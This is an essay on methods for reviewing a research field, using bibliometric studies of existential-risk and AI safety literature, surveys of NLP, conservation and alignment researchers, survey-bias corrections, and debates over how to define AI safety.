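The choice between full and fractional counting also matters in real data. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) applied both methods to co-authorship between 750 universities, using 1.28 million papers from 2014. Full counting put almost all the universities in one large mass, while fractional counting separated them largely by country. Under full counting, 702 papers, each with authors from more than 20 universities, accounted for 62% of the links. A panel should run its analysis both ways and, if the groups change, find out which documents are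 responsible.

### What the existential risk literature contains

Jehn and colleagues found ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, global resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. About a quarter of each year's documents concern AI, and nearly as many concern climate change. The AI cluster includes work by authors who think the risks are overstated, so its size reflects attention to the subject rather than agreement about the danger.

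The field's output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not fall that year. The pandemics cluster grew while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers switched to working on COVID-19, some of them outside academia.

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications, and few authors came from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 75% of the authors were men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. The proportion was about 85% in the food security cluster and close to half in pandemics and biotechnology. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. A small group wrote most of the documents in the food security cluster, so the cluster's size is a poor measure of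 how many people work on the problem.

Nuclear war does not form a cluster, although it helped to inspire the field. Research on asteroids and ecological collapse is also largely missing, and the team found nothing that examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. The field may have neglected these subjects, or the people who study them may use different words. Jehn and colleagues favour the second explanation for nuclear war, which had its own research community long before anyone used the field's two main terms. The search missed Jehn's own study of seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war because it mentions neither term. A panel should search again using the older field's vocabulary before it calls something a gap.

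Grouping documents by shared references also leaves many out. About half of the original documents had no link to the main body, because they cited different works or because OpenAlex had faulty reference lists. When the team read these documents by hand, they found many books and much criticism of the field, including Cremer and Kemp's call to make it more democratic. A panel that relied on the software alone would have missed many of the critics it most needed to read. Critics from another discipline are especially easy to miss, since they tend to cite that discipline's literature.

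Field members also decided what counted as relevant. They removed eight clusters that most of the nine authors judged unrelated to existential or global catastrophic risk, and three more after closer reading. Five of the nine worked at two of the four institutes that the review identifies as central, and Open Philanthropy funded the research. Most of the decisions were probably easy, such as rejecting papers about a patient's "existential" fears. But they kept transhumanism, partly because many early researchers had ties to it, even though the review says it does not directly concern understanding or managing these risks. An outsider might have voted differently. A simple check would be to give the same lists of titles to a few people from disaster studies or public health and publish both sets of votes.

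### How fast AI safety is growing

Jehn and colleagues' search misses much AI safety research, because researchers post a lot of technical work on online forums or present it at machine-learning conferences without using either search term. Two other datasets cover some of this work.

The count of papers that credit Open Philanthropy came from a larger project in 2026. The project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The four categories were AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers in AI safety.

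| Year | AI safety's share | AI safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The other dataset, a headcount, put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with roughly 600 people doing technical research and 500 working on policy, governance, advocacy and related subjects. An earlier count by the same person found about 300 people in the technical group and 100 in the other in 2022.

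If a quantity grows from *N*₀ to *N*₁ in *t* years, its average annual growth is (*N*₁/*N*₀)^(1/*t*) − 1, and its doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln(*N*₁/*N*₀). The formulas give very different results when applied to these figures.

| Measure | Start | End | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on existential or global catastrophic risk | 10 in 2010 | 150 in 2023 | 23% | 3.3 years |
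| AI safety papers at the three conferences | 9 in 2019 | 744 in 2025 | 109% | 11 months |
| AI safety's share of accepted papers | 0.33% in 2019 | 8.3% in 2026 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| AI safety staff, technical | 300 in 2022 | 600 in 2025 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| AI safety staff, all | 400 in 2022 | 1,100 in 2025 | 40% | 2.1 years |

Part of the difference between the second and third rows comes from the conferences, which accepted 29% more papers each year between 2019 and 2025. A topic with a constant share of those papers would have grown at the same rate. The starting figure is also small, and if the model had found 18 safety papers in 2019 instead of nine, the annual growth in the number of papers would be 86%, not 109%.

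The larger reason is that the datasets cover different people. The headcount includes only staff at organisations that its compiler recognised as working on AI safety, while anyone can write a safety paper. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the project could retrieve had one, or 16%. Papers with such a link increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased about 200-fold. The project probably missed around a tenth of the links. It also could not retrieve the full text of 45 of the 2026 papers, but the proportion would be below 20% even if all 45 had a link.

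Much of the growth therefore comes from machine-learning researchers who took up safety topics without joining the field's own institutions. They may have been persuaded to help with AI safety, or the label may now cover work they would have done anyway. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and training models to follow human intentions for another 457. Both kinds of work can be useful to a company with little interest in catastrophic risk. Whatever the explanation, a panel that interviewed only people from known safety organisations would miss the researchers behind about five in six recent conference papers.

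The headcount relies on estimates that its compiler made from websites, LinkedIn and published work. The 2025 list also includes organisations that the 2022 list missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better coverage. Using only the 2025 list avoids this problem and gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff. But that figure is probably too low, because each organisation is counted as having had its present number of staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. The true rate for technical staff may be between 21% and 26%, if the coverage of small and foreign groups did not change much in other ways.

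Staff at some of the organisations also disputed their entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff where the list had 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant kind of AI governance. The figure of 1,100 is best read as a rough estimate of the size of the field's dedicated organisations, and it leaves out many university researchers and several Chinese groups.

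### Classification errors and AI-written papers

When a subject makes up a small part of a large collection, even a low error rate can produce many false hits. The language model classified about 53,500 conference papers as outside AI safety and 2,328 as safety research. If it wrongly labels 1% of papers outside the field as safety research, about 535 of those 2,328, or 23%, would be false hits.

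The real error rate was probably below 1%, at least in 2019. A 1% rate would have produced about 27 false hits that year, but the model found only nine safety papers. Even if all nine were wrong, the rate would be 0.33%, or about 180 false hits over the whole collection. The rate may have risen since, because the conferences now accept many more papers about language models, and some of these are hard to classify. A paper on why chatbots make things up, for example, could reasonably go under either safety or truthfulness.

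Errors of this size would not change the main result. With a 1% error rate, about 110 of the 999 papers counted as safety research in 2026 would not belong there, and safety's share that year would fall from 8.3% to 7.4%. Errors matter more for small topics such as AI control, where the model found only nine papers and a handful of mistakes could double or halve the total. AI control is research on keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to cause harm. Researchers also publish much of this work outside the main conferences, so a panel should not conclude from nine papers that almost nobody is doing it.

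To measure the model's errors, a panel can have two people label a random sample of papers from each year without seeing the model's answers. Estimating how many relevant papers the model missed takes a larger sample than estimating how many it wrongly included. If reviewers check 300 rejected papers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate among rejected papers is below about 1%, which could still mean about 535 missed papers. Checking extra papers from the neighbouring categories is more efficient, because most of the mistakes are likely to be there.

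Even with a perfect classifier, paper counts are now a less reliable measure of a field's growth because AI can write papers. If AI doubles each researcher's output, the number of papers doubles even though nobody has joined the field. Some of those papers may contain real discoveries, but the total no longer indicates how many people are working on a subject or how much thought they have given it. This problem affects Jehn and colleagues' figures, which end in 2023, less than the conference figures for 2025 and 2026. Safety's share of all papers is a somewhat better guide than the raw number, since researchers in every topic use AI, though perhaps not equally. A panel should also count distinct authors each year and have specialists read a random sample of papers to see how many contain a result they would use.

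### Testing a field against its founding aim

Growth figures do not show whether a field is doing what its members set out to do. In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez and five colleagues examined this question for cognitive science, in which several disciplines study the mind together. They wrote that its founders had wanted a "cohesive subject matter, complementary methods, and integrated theories". To check whether the field had developed this way, they looked at the departments of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, the literature those authors cited, the training of staff in cognitive science departments, and the courses universities taught. They also grouped journals by their citations to one another.

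Núñez and colleagues found that psychology dominated cognitive science and that the field had neither a coherent core of theory nor a consistent curriculum. In their view, the field was still multidisciplinary, with several disciplines working side by side, and had failed to become interdisciplinary by merging them into something new. A sister journal published eleven replies.

Some of the disagreement was about what the founders had wanted. For *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Gentner (2019) asked two of them, Don Norman and Allan Collins. Norman denied ever believing that there would be a single coherent view of cognition, and said that no discipline has one. Collins recalled only that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues, and that a journal about the connections between them seemed a good idea. Both men were recalling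 events from four decades earlier, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with the question. But their accounts fit passages in two documents from the time, neither of which proposes a single theory. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation defined the field by a shared research objective, to discover how the mind represents and computes. When Collins set out the journal's mission in 1980, he promised more linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience.

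If the founders wanted breadth, the evidence that the field fell short is stronger, and Gentner accepts it. Several people have measured psychology's share in different ways.

| What was counted | Period | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in a sample year (Gentner) | 1978 | about 25% |
| The same | 2008 | over 50% |
| Submissions whose authors named psychology as a field (Cooper, cited by Gentner) | 2002–2006 | 78.0% |
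| The same | 2015–2019 | 70.7% |
| First authors from psychology departments in two cognitive science journals (Abburu and Mukherjee) | 2012–2022 | 57% |

The last figure in the table comes from Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*. They found almost the same proportion, 59%, in the journal *Psychological Science*, and the two fields' most common keywords were also very similar. The percentages in the table should not be read as a single trend, because people who work in other departments may still call their research psychology. Cooper also found that the share of submissions naming AI or computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. In 2010 Gentner extended the earlier trend and warned that psychologists would take over the journal completely by 2038, but Cooper's later figures suggest a plateau. Any forecast based on the growth rates of AI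 safety could fail in the same way.

Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, had already tested *Cognitive Science* against its 1980 mission, using 904 articles and the journals they cited. They looked for sets of journals that the same articles tended to cite, and asked which set *Cognitive Science* belonged to in each decade. In the 1980s it did not fit neatly into any of the older disciplines. In the 1990s it was connected to four of the five sets, and by 2005–2008 its main connection was to cognitive psychology, though this was weak (0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1). The number and membership of the sets also changed with the software and its settings.

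According to *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (Schunn, 2019), Núñez and colleagues' grouping of journals had a more basic fault. Their method, hierarchical clustering, places each journal on a single branch of a tree, even if the journal connects psychology, linguistics and computer science and so belongs on several. Psychologists also tend to cite psychology, so a field with many psychologists will usually end up on the psychology branch whatever they write about. Even so, between 2000 and 2014 the main cognitive science journals grew closer to each other and further from the traditional psychology journals, which is hard to reconcile with a simple takeover by psychology.

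Most of the other replies objected to the standard of success. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, argued that the criteria did not suit the field, which they considered thriving. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that cognitive science did not develop as its founders expected, but describes it as alive and well. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, held that the field still has a coherent subject, the nature and origin of minds. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, thought that the field had moved much closer to cognitive psychology but remained distinctively interdisciplinary. Several of these people have a stake in the answer, including Goldstone, a former editor of the journal. Still, they have a point, because a field can abandon its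 original plan for a better one.

Psychology's large share is the hardest result to interpret. Psychologists may have crowded out everyone else, or cognitive science may have changed psychology so much that the two became difficult to tell apart. Gentner sees some truth in the second explanation, as do Leydesdorff and Goldstone. Counting departments cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both would produce the same numbers. Citations to the journal are more informative. In 2004 its articles drew mainly on psychology and neighbouring subjects, but a much wider range of researchers cited them, including people in computing.

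A panel running such a test should take the aim from documents written at the time and decide in advance which result would count as failure. For existential risk research, the panel could test Bostrom's 2002 decision to treat separate dangers as a single class. If that was worth doing, people who study different dangers should draw on some of the same work. Jehn and colleagues found that every cluster shares at least a few references with the others, and that most of the smaller ones overlap more with another cluster than with the founding texts. This is mildly encouraging, but they added up all the links between each pair of clusters, so larger clusters show more overlap just because they contain more documents. Dividing each total by the number of possible pairs of documents would give a fairer comparison, and the team's published data should make this easy.

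## Surveying members about their beliefs and values

Publications record what researchers were willing to defend in public. Someone can publish on a method while privately doubting that it will work, and two co-authors can want the same result for different reasons. Members of a field also act on guesses about what their colleagues think, and these guesses can stay wrong for years without anyone noticing. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the computer scientist Anna Rogers recalled a research group that felt it had to work on BERT, a language model, because that was the trend. As a young postdoc, Rogers thought, "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?"

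An anonymous survey can bring out private doubts. If researchers report both what they think about each topic and what they expect their colleagues to think, the survey can also show where they misjudge their colleagues' views. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who surveyed their own discipline this way in 2009, suspected that a field's received wisdom reflects "what most people think most people think".

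### Comparing real and perceived opinion

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) borrowed the idea for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Their NLP Community Metasurvey is a good model for other fields.

They first defined the population as anyone with at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, which came to 6,323 people. Anyone can check this definition because it relies on a public record. The team then wrote 32 statements on issues researchers were already arguing about, and tested them on about 26 people in six rounds to find unclear or leading wording. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer. After each group of statements,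 respondents guessed what share of the population would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. Because the population was clearly defined, they knew whose opinions they were guessing.

The team advertised the survey in May and June 2022 by mailing list, on Twitter and at a conference. It also sent personal invitations to senior authors and promised $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 belonged to the target population, and the published results cover only them. They made up about 5% of that population.

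| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
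| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey, but it is hard to interpret. People with no idea what their colleagues think will probably choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that the average guess of 47% reflects this uncertainty, so it may not mean respondents believed that about half their colleagues were enthusiastic about scaling. Statements where the average guess was further from 50% than the true figure, such as the one on explainable models, are better evidence of a misconception. Similarly, half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic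 structure, but the average guess was below 40%, which uncertainty alone wouldn't produce.

Respondents' confidence in their guesses did not predict their accuracy. Those who felt completely confident were the least accurate group, with an average error of 20.9 percentage points. A panel that asks a few confident veterans what the field thinks may therefore get a less accurate answer than one that asks people who are less sure.

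In the survey, 82% of researchers wanted more work that draws on other sciences, yet they don't do it. Michael and colleagues suggest that few people know how to get useful results that way. If so, announcing the 82% figure would change little, and training or joint projects might help more. Some researchers may also have agreed with statements to show which camp they belong to.

Language research has changed a great deal since then. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after the survey closed, and in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues described many NLP researchers as having an "existential crisis" over what was left for them to do. The field had already grown from 715 people publishing in its main venues in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, according to *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023).

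*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in NLP and related fields. Only 29% considered current NLP systems intelligent, and 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research. In a 2022 survey, 57% had agreed that recent work was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. The difference doesn't show that researchers became more sceptical, because the questions were different and the later sample included neuroscientists and linguists. To measure whether views have changed, a field has to ask the same population the same questions again.

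### Testing whether a field has split into camps

In the 2010s conservationists argued bitterly in public about the purpose of their work. Supporters of "new conservation" wanted to protect nature because people benefit from it, and favoured markets and partnerships with corporations. Defenders of "traditional conservation" wanted to protect nature for its own sake, mainly through state-run protected areas. *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether ordinary conservationists belonged to these camps.

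The researchers drew 38 statements from the published debate and used mailing lists and social media to invite conservationists to rate them on a seven-point scale. After removing duplicates, incomplete answers and people with no experience in conservation, they had 9,264 respondents from 149 countries. They looked for sets of statements that people tended to answer alike. The same three sets appeared in two random thirds of the data, and the team checked them against the last third.

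| Dimension | A typical view | Respondents opposed overall |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred conservation | Conservation should not harm poor people | 5.4% |
| Science-led ecocentrism | Science should set the goals, and nature matters for its own sake | 2.3% |
| Conservation through capitalism | Corporations can be a positive force | 28.1% |

Sandbrook and colleagues found that respondents did not divide into the two camps. If they had, people who scored high on the first and third dimensions would have scored low on the second, and vice versa. But scores on the three dimensions were not substantially correlated, and the researchers found no separate groups when they searched for clusters. Most respondents supported both people-centred conservation and science-led ecocentrism, which the public debate had treated as rivals.

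The result made it harder to claim that conservationists had to pick one of two sides, and it showed that they disagreed more about corporations and markets than about the value of nature. It also undermined the main debaters' claim to speak for the field. They were mostly senior North Americans, while respondents from Africa, Asia and South and Central America favoured people-centred conservation more and science-led ecocentrism less. A commentary, *Diverse contributions benefit people and nature* (2019), argued that this diversity would benefit conservation policy as governments negotiated new biodiversity targets.

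But "not divided" understates the disagreement. The University of Cambridge, where the lead author worked, told the public that conservationists agreed on goals but were "deeply split" over whether to put an economic value on nature. They also disagreed strongly about whether it is acceptable to move people out of protected areas. And respondents never had to choose between aims. Someone who supports both wildlife and poor farmers still has to decide what happens when a new reserve would take the farmers' land.

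Existential risk researchers could use the same method to test the three waves that Beard and Torres described. The statements might include "Extinction would be bad mainly because of the future people who would never exist" and "A probability estimate is useful even when there is little evidence for it". If the waves are only a convenient way to tell the field's history, the answers should not fall into three groups. To avoid the weakness in the conservation survey, the panel could also ask each person to divide 100 points of funding between competing aims.

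### Whether AI safety researchers think their field is on track

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) is AI safety's closest equivalent to the metasurvey. It reports answers from about 125 researchers in alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Nearly all of them were recruited through LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research.

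Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrives, or that current work covered the plausible approaches well. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, but made several other mistakes about them:

- They expected their colleagues to think AGI would arrive within five years. Most did not think so.
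- They expected colleagues to see safety research and work on AI's capabilities as incompatible, but most respondents rejected that view.
- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate.

The first mistake may stop people from even proposing a field review, because they assume their colleagues would feel too busy for one.

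AE Studio favours neglected approaches to alignment, and Berg and colleagues took respondents' pessimism about current research as support for funding more such approaches. That pessimism could equally support slowing AI development, which about two thirds of respondents favoured. It is also unclear how well the sample represents the field, even though it looks large beside the 2025 estimate of roughly 600 technical staff. A forum post mostly reaches people who already read the forum, so the survey probably missed many of the machine-learning researchers who now write most of the safety papers at the main conferences.

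In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran a more specialised survey called *What is the alignment community thinking*. It combined a panel of 14 researchers with open polls on a forum for effective altruists. Only 3 of 73 forum respondents agreed with the statement that the field was making good progress on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) and that research was on track. The panel also leaned towards disagreement. The statement contains two claims, so someone who saw good progress but thought it too slow had no clear way to answer. A reader also pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML accepted the criticism. Another reader, commenting on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, said that their answers could range from strong disagreement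 to strong agreement, depending on how CaML defined its terms.

Interviews can give reasons that a rating scale can't. The 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) often named insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument and too little independent thought as mistakes the AI safety movement had made. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, and not every topic came up in every conversation. The answers therefore can't show how common each view is, but they are a good source of statements for a later survey.

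All three projects may understate how much opinion has moved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported in 2026 that some researchers had become much more optimistic. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. A survey of current staff would exclude him and make the field look more pessimistic than the people who have studied the problem. It would also exclude people who quit because they thought the work was hopeless, so the panel should report former members' answers separately.

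Surveys of AI researchers in general answer a different question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, of whom 9%, or about ten people, worked in AI safety. Many of the others had barely heard of basic ideas in the field. The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in AI, after reading a summary of the argument for it. But when researchers in another large survey described their main worry about AI in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Both results could be true of the same people, since a problem can be important without being anyone's greatest worry. (Some surveyors instead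 ask experts to rank research topics, as in *Expert Survey* (2025).)

### When critics don't answer

Suppose a field has 1,000 members and 300 of them are critics of its direction. The critics expect the survey to change nothing, so only 20% of them answer, compared with 40% of everyone else. The panel receives 60 answers from critics and 280 from others, so critics appear to make up 60 / 340, or about 18%, of the field. The usual margin of error would give a range of about 14% to 22%, which doesn't include the true figure of 30%.

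More generally, if critics make up a share *p* of the field and answer at rate *a*, while others answer at rate *b*, their apparent share is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), whatever the size of the field. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, *Thousands of AI Authors* tried to recruit more people after complaints that its predecessors had too few respondents. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct this bias unless the two response rates become more alike.

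The bias can also run the other way, when people with a grievance are the most eager to answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 researchers about paid online workers who use AI to do their tasks, warns that people who saw this as a problem were more likely to take part. A panel that doesn't know which way the bias runs can publish a range. If critics are between half and twice as likely as others to answer, and they make up 18% of respondents, they could make up about 10% to 30% of all members.

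Weighting corrects for groups that are over-represented in the sample. In the metasurvey, 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. Of the Americans, 61% thought that a model trained only on text could understand language. Since the overall figure was 51%, about 37% of the others must have agreed. Using the association's proportions instead gives 0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37%, or about 45%, so a narrow majority becomes a minority. This is only a rough correction, because the association's members are not quite the same population. Weighting also works only if, within each country, people who answered think like those who didn't. If critics everywhere are less likely to respond, weighting by country won't correct for their absence.

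Following up non-responders deals with that problem more directly. In the example, the panel could pick 66 of the 660 people who did not answer at random, phone them and ask only the two or three most important questions. If all 66 reply, about 24 (36%) should be critics. Weighting the results for responders and non-responders by each group's share of the total gives 0.34 × 18% + 0.66 × 36%, or about 30%, which matches the true share. With only 66 people in the follow-up, the estimate could easily be off by seven or eight points, but it is no longer biased. In practice some people will still not answer, so the panel should report how many.

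A panel can do this only if it starts with a list of members. Michael and colleagues advertised openly, so nobody knows how many eligible people saw the invitation and ignored it. Their 5% is the share of the population that answered, not a response rate.

### Anonymity in a small field

Critics have less reason to stay silent if nobody can identify them, but removing names often doesn't prevent identification. Sandbrook and colleagues sorted people by gender, age, seniority, type of education and continent, using categories that allow 1,800 combinations. Their 9,264 respondents averaged about five per combination. In a survey with 125 respondents, many would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague or funder who knew those five facts could look up their answers.

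Sandbrook and colleagues kept their data private, as their ethics approval required. AE Studio published its anonymised data, with a tool for filtering respondents by their characteristics. Open data lets critics check the analysis, but in a field of a few hundred people it can expose someone who criticised an employer. A reasonable compromise is to publish totals, leave out results for any group smaller than about ten, and let an independent statistician check the raw data under a confidentiality agreement. Written comments need the same care, because colleagues may recognise the writer from a favourite argument or turn of phrase.

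An outside organisation can remind members who haven't answered the survey while keeping the answers anonymous. It gives each member a single-use code and keeps two separate lists, one of the codes that people have used and one of the answers, with nothing to connect them. The first list shows who needs a reminder without revealing what anyone said. The field's main funder and largest employers should not have access to either list.

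For the most sensitive questions, each respondent can toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin. About half of all respondents will say "yes" because of the coin, so if 60% say "yes" in total, the true share is about 20%. However, this estimate is less precise than one from direct answers. With 125 respondents, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the method suits a large field better than a small one.

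## Deciding what belongs to the field

Listing a field's members for a survey means deciding who belongs to it. Similarly, Michael and colleagues could count papers at the main venues only because someone had already decided which venues those were.

Sociologists call this kind of decision "boundary work", meaning what researchers say and do to mark who and what belongs to their field. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, introduced the idea to explain how scientists set themselves apart from everyone else. Philosophers had long failed to find a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Gieryn pointed out that people still draw the line every day, for example when universities teach chemistry but not alchemy, or when the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

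Scientists also describe science differently depending on whom they want to keep out. John Tyndall, who gave public lectures on science in Victorian London, competed with both the Church and engineers for respect and money. He presented science as useful and factual when competing with the Church, but as abstract theory when competing with engineers, who had built steam engines with little help from scientists.

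In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists fought to keep out phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on people's skulls. The anatomists won. George Combe, a leading phrenologist, failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. His critics had a good case. When one of them took measurements that contradicted one of Combe's theories, Combe replied that phrenology dealt only in estimates. But the anatomists also had jobs and reputations to protect. A boundary can be justified even when it benefits the people who draw it, so a panel should consider its effects as well as their motives.

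Gieryn expected the same of specialities within science. If AI safety includes work on bias in hiring software, a researcher who studies it can apply for AI safety grants, AI safety researchers review her papers, newcomers find them on reading lists, and a minister who wants advice on AI safety may call her. Otherwise she has to look to another field for these things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, add that such effects grow stronger once a field has its own journals, conferences and funders, which is a reason to examine the boundary early.

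Their paper uses a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering, which tries to improve a concept as well as describe it. Another field could follow the same steps:

1. State the definition that people profess. Mission statements, syllabuses and calls for grant applications are good places to find it.
2. Find the definition that they apply. Look at what funders pay for and conferences accept, or give members short descriptions of borderline projects and ask which ones belong.
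3. List the purposes that a definition should serve, before comparing candidates.
4. Test each candidate on hard cases. If it gives an answer that almost nobody can accept, change it.

### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that many researchers and organisations say they define AI safety in roughly the same way, as projects that aim to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They argue that in practice people often use one of two narrower definitions. One covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which has methods for finding hazards in a system, estimating how likely they are and reducing them.

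Most of their evidence comes from papers and websites, so they are comparing what people write in one place with what they write in another. Decisions about what to cover are better evidence of the definition people apply. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing in other ways. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections, including one from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

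When the government founded the institute in 2023, the prime minister promised that it would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, as The Independent recalled. But in 2025 its chair insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). He may have been describing where most of the staff's effort went, but his statement made the institute's new, narrower scope seem like its original one.

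Two international documents also have scopes that neither "any harm" nor "catastrophic harm" describes well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dropped the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but kept its coverage of AI's effects on jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers sexual abuse images and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, like Kyle, said they narrowed their scope partly because other bodies were covering the rest.

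Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a definition to serve two purposes. It should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Typical projects range from tests of whether hostile inputs can trick a model to philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. What unites them is the aim of reducing harm from AI.
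2. Restricting the field to catastrophes would cut out typical work for no good reason. Most technical research uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data. Restricting the field to engineering would cut out philosophy and much work on governance.
3. A definition that went beyond harm would add projects with no common thread.
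4. Researchers will prevent the most harm if people choose projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they can help to prevent. Narrower definitions rule some of them out before anyone has compared them.
5. All research that aims to reduce harm from AI therefore belongs. People who work on social harms and people who work on catastrophes should publish in the same places, and both should have a say in policy. AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

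Bias, privacy and catastrophic misuse make good test cases because the three definitions treat them differently.

| Research on | Any harm from AI | Catastrophic harm from future AI | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that favours men | In | Out | In if it measures or fixes the fault, out if it asks what fairness requires |
| A chatbot that reveals personal details from its training data | In | Out | In if it looks for or closes the leak, out if it asks who should own the data |
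| A model that helps someone make a biological weapon | In | In, but only for future models | Tests of the model are in, licensing rules are out |

The weapon case shows that the catastrophic definition, if used, should omit the word "future". The Singapore Consensus reports that AI models already do better than experts with PhDs on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could be misused.

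Even the wide definition has limits, and it could include only some of a bias researcher's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that it leaves out some research on the ethics of AI, such as work on who may legitimately use an algorithm to make decisions about other people. It may also leave out work on explaining an algorithm's decisions so that people can challenge them, if the aim is to treat people justly rather than to prevent further harm.

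The first two steps are convincing as criticism of the narrower definitions, but people who share an aim don't always need to share a field. Engineers who design seat belts and epidemiologists who study exhaust fumes both reduce harm from cars, but few people would want them to share a journal.

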